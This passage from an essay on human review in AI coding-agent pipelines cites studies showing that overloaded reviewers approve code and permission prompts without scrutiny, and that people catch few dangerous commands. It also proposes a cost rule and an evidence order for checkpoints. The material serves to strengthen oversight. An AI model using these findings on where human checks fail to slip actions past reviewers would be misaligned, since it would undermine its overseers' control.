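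The wrong suggestions therefore narrowed the interns' thinking without measurably making them less accurate. With only 39 interns in the main analysis, the study could have missed a modest effect. Staal and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which wrong information biased doctors, including experienced ones, towards a wrong diagnosis. They suggest that interns may be less vulnerable because they reason more deliberately and rely less on recognising patterns. None of these experiments followed a label through several handovers, so they don't measure how certainty builds along a chain.

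### How developers approve plans and code

Developers now have so much work to approve that it is difficult to do so carefully. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer. By April 2026, the total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load had about doubled.

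The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers may read a pull request carefully and approve it without comment, but a doubled load makes that less likely.

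The company didn't reverse a larger share of its changes, and the merge rate stayed about the same. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects. These measures would probably miss the shop's error, since the status refresh does no harm and nobody would have reason to remove it.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its other actions without a close look. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, 61% often approved at least one kind of agent action, such as accessing the internet, without a close look. Among the other developers the figure was 67%, and the difference wasn't statistically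 significant. These are self-reports from a sample that wasn't meant to be representative.

Frequent approval requests seem to make reviewers less reliable. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's coding tool approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the high rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But the blog Hyrax cites an Anthropic test in which people caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used these data to promote its automated alternative. Recognising a dangerous command is also a different task from judging a diagnosis.

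According to the same blog, users reject agents' plans 39% of the time, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than permission prompts, but doesn't show that the plans they reject are the faulty ones. In He, Demartini and Gadiraju's *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight. Letting them take part in planning and execution helped repair imperfect plans, but plausible wrong plans still misled them, and in some tasks their changes made the plan worse.

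*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) found that developers allowed to use AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Agents now produce far more code, so that share may no longer apply. None of these studies measures how often developers catch a wrong diagnosis in an agent's plan.

### When a checkpoint is worth its cost

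A checkpoint is worthwhile on average if

*P*(wrong) × *P*(caught) × loss avoided > cost of the check + cost of false alarms.

Here *P*(wrong) is the probability that the diagnosis is wrong, and *P*(caught) is the probability that the person rejects a diagnosis when it is wrong. The cost of false alarms is the probability that the diagnosis is right, times the probability that the person objects when it is right, times the cost of dealing with an objection.

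The table shows the rule applied to the shop at two points. All the figures are invented, on the assumption that a person who sees the complaints and payment records before planning catches more wrong diagnoses than one who later sees a finished repair with passing tests.

| | Before planning | After coding and testing |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses that are wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong diagnoses caught | 60% | 25% |
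| Loss avoided by each catch | $3,000 | $2,800 |
| **Expected loss avoided** | **$360** | **$140** |
| Cost of the person's time | $50 | $100 |
| Right diagnoses questioned | 10% | 10% |
| Cost of each false alarm | $100 | $300 |
| **Expected cost of check and false alarms** | **$58** | **$124** |
| **Net gain** | **$302** | **$16** |

With these figures, the early check is worthwhile if more than about 3% of diagnoses are wrong, and the late check only if more than about 18% are. Doing both is harder to justify, because 10% of the diagnoses approved at the early check would still be wrong, which is below the late check's threshold. However, this calculation leaves out coding mistakes, which a late check can also catch.

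Most of the early check's advantage comes from showing the person the payment records. If the late reviewer also had those records and caught 60% of wrong diagnoses, the net gain from late review would rise from $16 to $212. The remaining $90 comes from shorter reading, cheaper false alarms and less wasted work. Agents can write a repair cheaply, so discarding one costs little compared with releasing it and charging more customers twice.

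A check can be worthwhile even if it raises more false alarms than it catches errors. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, an independent second reader found 82 more cancers in 99,013 screenings but also recalled 530 more women who didn't have cancer. Whether the second reading is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary recall.

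The rule also treats each check separately, but a person's attention is limited. If each added checkpoint makes the person less careful at the others, *P*(caught) falls for all of them. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) therefore recommends human review for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unclear instructions, but not for routine work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted agents to stop before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted them to stop when instructions were ambiguous.

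A repair to the shop's payment code would qualify under either standard. For less critical bugs, a pipeline could ask a person to review the case when two independently made diagnoses disagree. It should probably also send the reviewer a random sample of cases where the diagnoses agree, because agents that share an error would never trigger the checkpoint.

### What to give the person, and in what order

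The person, like an AI reviewer, should see the evidence before the pipeline's conclusion. The table gives a possible order for the shop and shows how much testing each part has had.

| What the person receives | In the shop | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Symptoms, in the users' words | The complaints | Only with AI reviewers, which missed conflicts with requirements they hadn't seen |
| 2. Raw evidence | Payment records and logs | Not as a separate measure with human reviewers |
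| 3. A request for their own view | "What do you think happened, and what would you check?" | Partly, in breast screening, where the results were mixed |
| 4. The diagnosis and its rivals | Stale cache, retry after a timeout, customers pressing the button twice | Hardly: experiments gave doctors lists of suggestions, but not for software faults |
| 5. An observation that would refute the diagnosis | The database still showing "unpaid" at the second charge | Only with models, which did better when they looked for a fact that separated two answers |

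People who are asked for their own view first can become attached to it. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* describes experiments in which family physicians gave a diagnosis and then saw a list of suggestions. The researchers suspected that the physicians used the list to confirm their first idea, which was usually on it, rather than to question it. A developer who suspected the cache before reading the pipeline's report could likewise take the report as confirmation. Even if they agree with the agent, the observation in the last row gives them something to check.

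Writing the request also takes time, though a sentence or two would be enough. Like a second diagnosing agent, the person should have the original records before answering.

No study has tested this whole procedure on software diagnoses. A team could test it by occasionally inserting a known wrong diagnosis at the checkpoint, in a test environment, and counting how many people reject it. Repeating the trial with correct diagnoses would show how often people object by mistake. The team could then replace the invented catch and false-alarm rates in the cost rule with measured ones.
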